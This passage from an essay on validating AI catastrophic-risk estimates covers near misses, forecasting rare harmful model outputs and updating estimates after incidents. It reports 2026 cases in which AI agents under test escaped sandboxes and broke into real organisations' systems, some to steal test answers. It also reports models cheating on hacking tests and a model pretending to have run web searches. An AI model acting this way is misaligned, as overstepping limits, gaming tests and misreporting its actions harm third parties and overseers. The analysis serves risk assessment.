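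Small losses can test the upper rows of the table, but this takes many years. Scenarios 1 to 3 should cause an average of 1.7 losses in ten years. Twice that rate would cause 3.4, and ten years of data couldn't reliably distinguish the two rates. Smaller incidents, such as outages costing a few million dollars, would be numerous enough for such a test, but a good match on those incidents would provide little evidence about scenarios 6 and 7 if those start in a different way.

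Near misses provide evidence closer to the tail. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Since then, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had engineers examine such events and calculate how likely each one was to lead to core damage, given what had already failed. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough accident rate without waiting for accidents.

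People can also read a near miss as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on several flights before the Challenger disaster. NASA officials said the seals had a safety factor of three because the worst erosion had gone only a third of the way through. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. Analysts can avoid misreading near misses this way by deciding in advance which events will raise the estimate.

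Experiments can test single steps in a scenario. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices an AI system, leave others without one, and compare how many complete a task. If 35 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 without it, the improvement is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 27. The interval excludes zero, but it is consistent with both an expert's forecast of 5 points and another's of 25.

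Teams can also make forecasts that resolve soon, such as whether police will attribute a given kind of attack to an AI agent within a year. If a team gives 50 independent events a 10% chance each, about five should happen. Rejecting the forecasts when ten or more happen would wrongly reject accurate forecasts 2.5% of the time, but if each event really had a 20% chance, it would reject the forecasts only 56% of the time.

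### Predicting rare model behaviour

AI companies can run a model thousands of times before releasing it, an advantage reactor operators don't have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such runs to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. For each query, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show an unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. They then examined how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

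Suppose the riskiest query in a typical 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, the method uses extreme value theory to forecast from a line fitted to the ten highest values in the test.

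Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores.

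The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as had been tested. The new queries always came from the same source as the old ones, but real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken far more computing.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They drew answers from a version of the model whose internal activity they had altered to make harmful answers more common. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

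Angell and colleagues' tests also show that asking a model once can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small models that answered one message at a time without step-by-step reasoning.

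Unlike these two studies, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared its forecasts with what happened after a release. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they measured the same behaviour in real use. They covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for one of the models, GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

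Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But overall, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

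Calculator hacking is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the method would miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. If the million conversations contain no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

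Even a perfect forecast of a model's behaviour would be only one input to a scenario's probability. The harm a dangerous answer causes depends on who asked, whether they can get the materials and whether anyone stops them. These methods also mostly examine single replies, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of steps. Williams and colleagues had to use another model to imitate the files and services an agent would have worked with. A judge model could hardly distinguish these imitations from real sessions, but they can't show everything an agent would do with a live internet connection.

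### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", in which models it was testing escaped a sandbox and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, and the sandbox was an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. Gold (2026) reports in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* that they got out through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to take the test answers, which they had reasoned were probably there.

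Other developers and testers then reported similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that in ten runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

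Published scenario sets covered such events only in general terms. The EU's Code of Practice names loss of control as a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Gold describes the breach as the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had warned about, but a warning has no probability or loss attached. All nine scenarios in SaferAI's cyber study start with a human attacker, and the Treasury's 2026 scenario starts with terrorists. None describes an AI agent that attacks a company to cheat on a test, so an analyst who used only the quantified sets would have given the event a probability of zero.

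OpenAI also had internal warnings. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of Hugging Face* (Metz and Stone) reports that by 26 May the company's models had reached the internet from their sandboxes and an internal team had noticed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. These near misses came weeks before the breach, so a team that had listed such events in advance as reasons to revise its estimate would have had to revise it in May.

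### How to update the estimate

These incidents show something about how often agents escape, so an analyst can use them to revise the estimate for any scenario that begins with an escape. In the worked example, suppose that scenario 7 always starts with an AI agent breaking into outside systems. Before 2026, the team expected one such break-in every two years and thought that 0.18% of them would lead to the full disaster. Multiplying 0.5 break-ins a year by 0.0018 gives the 0.0009 in the table.

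The team now counts five incidents in 2026: one at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at the AI Security Institute. If it gives its earlier judgement the same weight as four years of observation, the new rate is (2 + 5) ÷ (4 + 1) = 1.4 a year. The table shows this result and two others:

| How the team reads 2026 | Break-ins per year | Probability of scenario 7 | 99% VaR ($ billion) | Expected shortfall ($ billion) |
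|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incidents | 0.5 | 0.0009 | 20 | 177 |
| Five incidents, at face value | 1.4 | 0.0025 | 50 | 334 |
| Five found out of 15 that happened | 3.4 | 0.0061 | 50 | 676 |
| Five incidents, but new controls halve the future rate | 0.7 | 0.0013 | 20 | 212 |

The third row is a serious possibility. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen as saying of autonomous AI hacking that "we actually have no idea how widespread" it is. A jump in reported incidents may therefore reflect more searching rather than more escapes.

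Choosing what to count is just as hard. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs. The Institute's one security incident involved ten runs and 19 separate actions, 17 of them by a single model. The share of runs with a break-in or other unauthorised action was 1 in 23,500 at Anthropic and 1 in 12 at the Institute, about 1,900 times higher. The first figure covers many kinds of test, and the second covers one challenge in which agents went wrong unusually often. Neither is the rate for ordinary use, because the companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards for these tests and told the models to attack something.

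The 0.18% is harder to update. Five break-ins without a catastrophe only limit the chance of catastrophe per break-in to below 45%, by the same arithmetic as for five quiet years. The details of the break-ins are slightly more informative. The most serious damage in Anthropic's cases was access to credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data. One of its models kept attacking after identifying the target as real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

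One early step toward a catastrophe also happens often enough to measure. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five models in another study by the Institute tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of cases, and that the Institute considers these rates a lower bound. It adds that attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common forms of cheating. A few hundred runs of each new model would show whether the rate of attempted cheating is rising or falling.

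### Incident data and quality measures

The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. The central problem, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, is that nobody can validate a model of catastrophes without the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

The participants saw some value in backtesting, which means running a risk model on past years and comparing its output with what happened. But sources differ widely on how much damage an incident caused, so a model's output can match one database and not another. Developers may report only their successes. Public databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did.

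Analysts also need to know how much cybercrime there would have been without AI to measure how much AI adds. As more attackers use AI in ways that outsiders can't see, the records will no longer contain a comparison group without it. The participants therefore expected that researchers might have to measure AI's effect through uplift studies with recruited volunteers.

Workshop participants suggested judging a model partly by its internal behaviour until outcomes are available. Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter. In the worked example, expected shortfall depends heavily on the probability of scenario 7, but tripling the probability of scenario 1 would not change it. When inputs interact, Shapley values measure each input's average effect over every order in which the inputs could change. If the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model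 is at least coherent.

A coherent model can still be wrong. NASA managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the Shuttle on a flight would have passed any test of stability, since it hardly changed as evidence of damaged seals came in. Internal measures such as stability are useful for finding the inputs that most need outside evidence.

The workshop's most practical proposal is a register of assumptions, in which the team records what it assumed for each input, the evidence and its confidence. When something changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new type of attack, the team can see which numbers to revisit. Participants generally preferred reviewing estimates after such changes to relying only on a fixed schedule. An entry such as "agents cannot reach the internet from a sandbox" would have proved false in May 2026, and every scenario that relied on it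 would have needed a new estimate.

### Who should validate, and what to publish

Developers know their systems best, so some participants wanted them to produce the first risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. The workshop also warned against letting one organisation help a developer with its model and later audit it. Anthropic's response to its incidents partly follows this pattern. It reviewed the incidents itself with Irregular, which supplied the tests, and was discussing a separate review by the evaluator METR, with access to all the transcripts. Because Irregular was involved in the failure, only the METR review would be independent.

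Outside evaluators also need to know about failures. Companies may not report them if doing so could lead to a lawsuit, so the participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports through a third party because companies were reluctant to give data directly to their regulator. A similar body for AI could combine reports of near misses from several developers, since each developer has too few to show a trend.

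For anyone to check a tail estimate later, the team has to publish certain things before the events:

- the scenarios, with their probabilities, losses and date;
- the rates it expects for early steps and small losses over the next year;
- a definition of what counts as an incident, so that nobody argues afterwards about runs and actions;
- the events that would make it revise the estimate.

Afterwards, it should publish the counts, the number of runs or users behind them, how thoroughly anyone searched, and its earlier estimates, including the inaccurate ones. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend that companies include predictions and results about model behaviour in the documents they release with each model.

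Some details of the estimate would help attackers. The workshop supported sharing a model's high-level findings widely while reserving detailed scenarios, input values and parts of the model's structure for trusted technical bodies. Because outsiders can't score forecasts that are withheld from them, a team can deposit a dated copy of the full estimate with a regulator. The regulator can then compare it with events and publish how far off each number was without revealing the attack.
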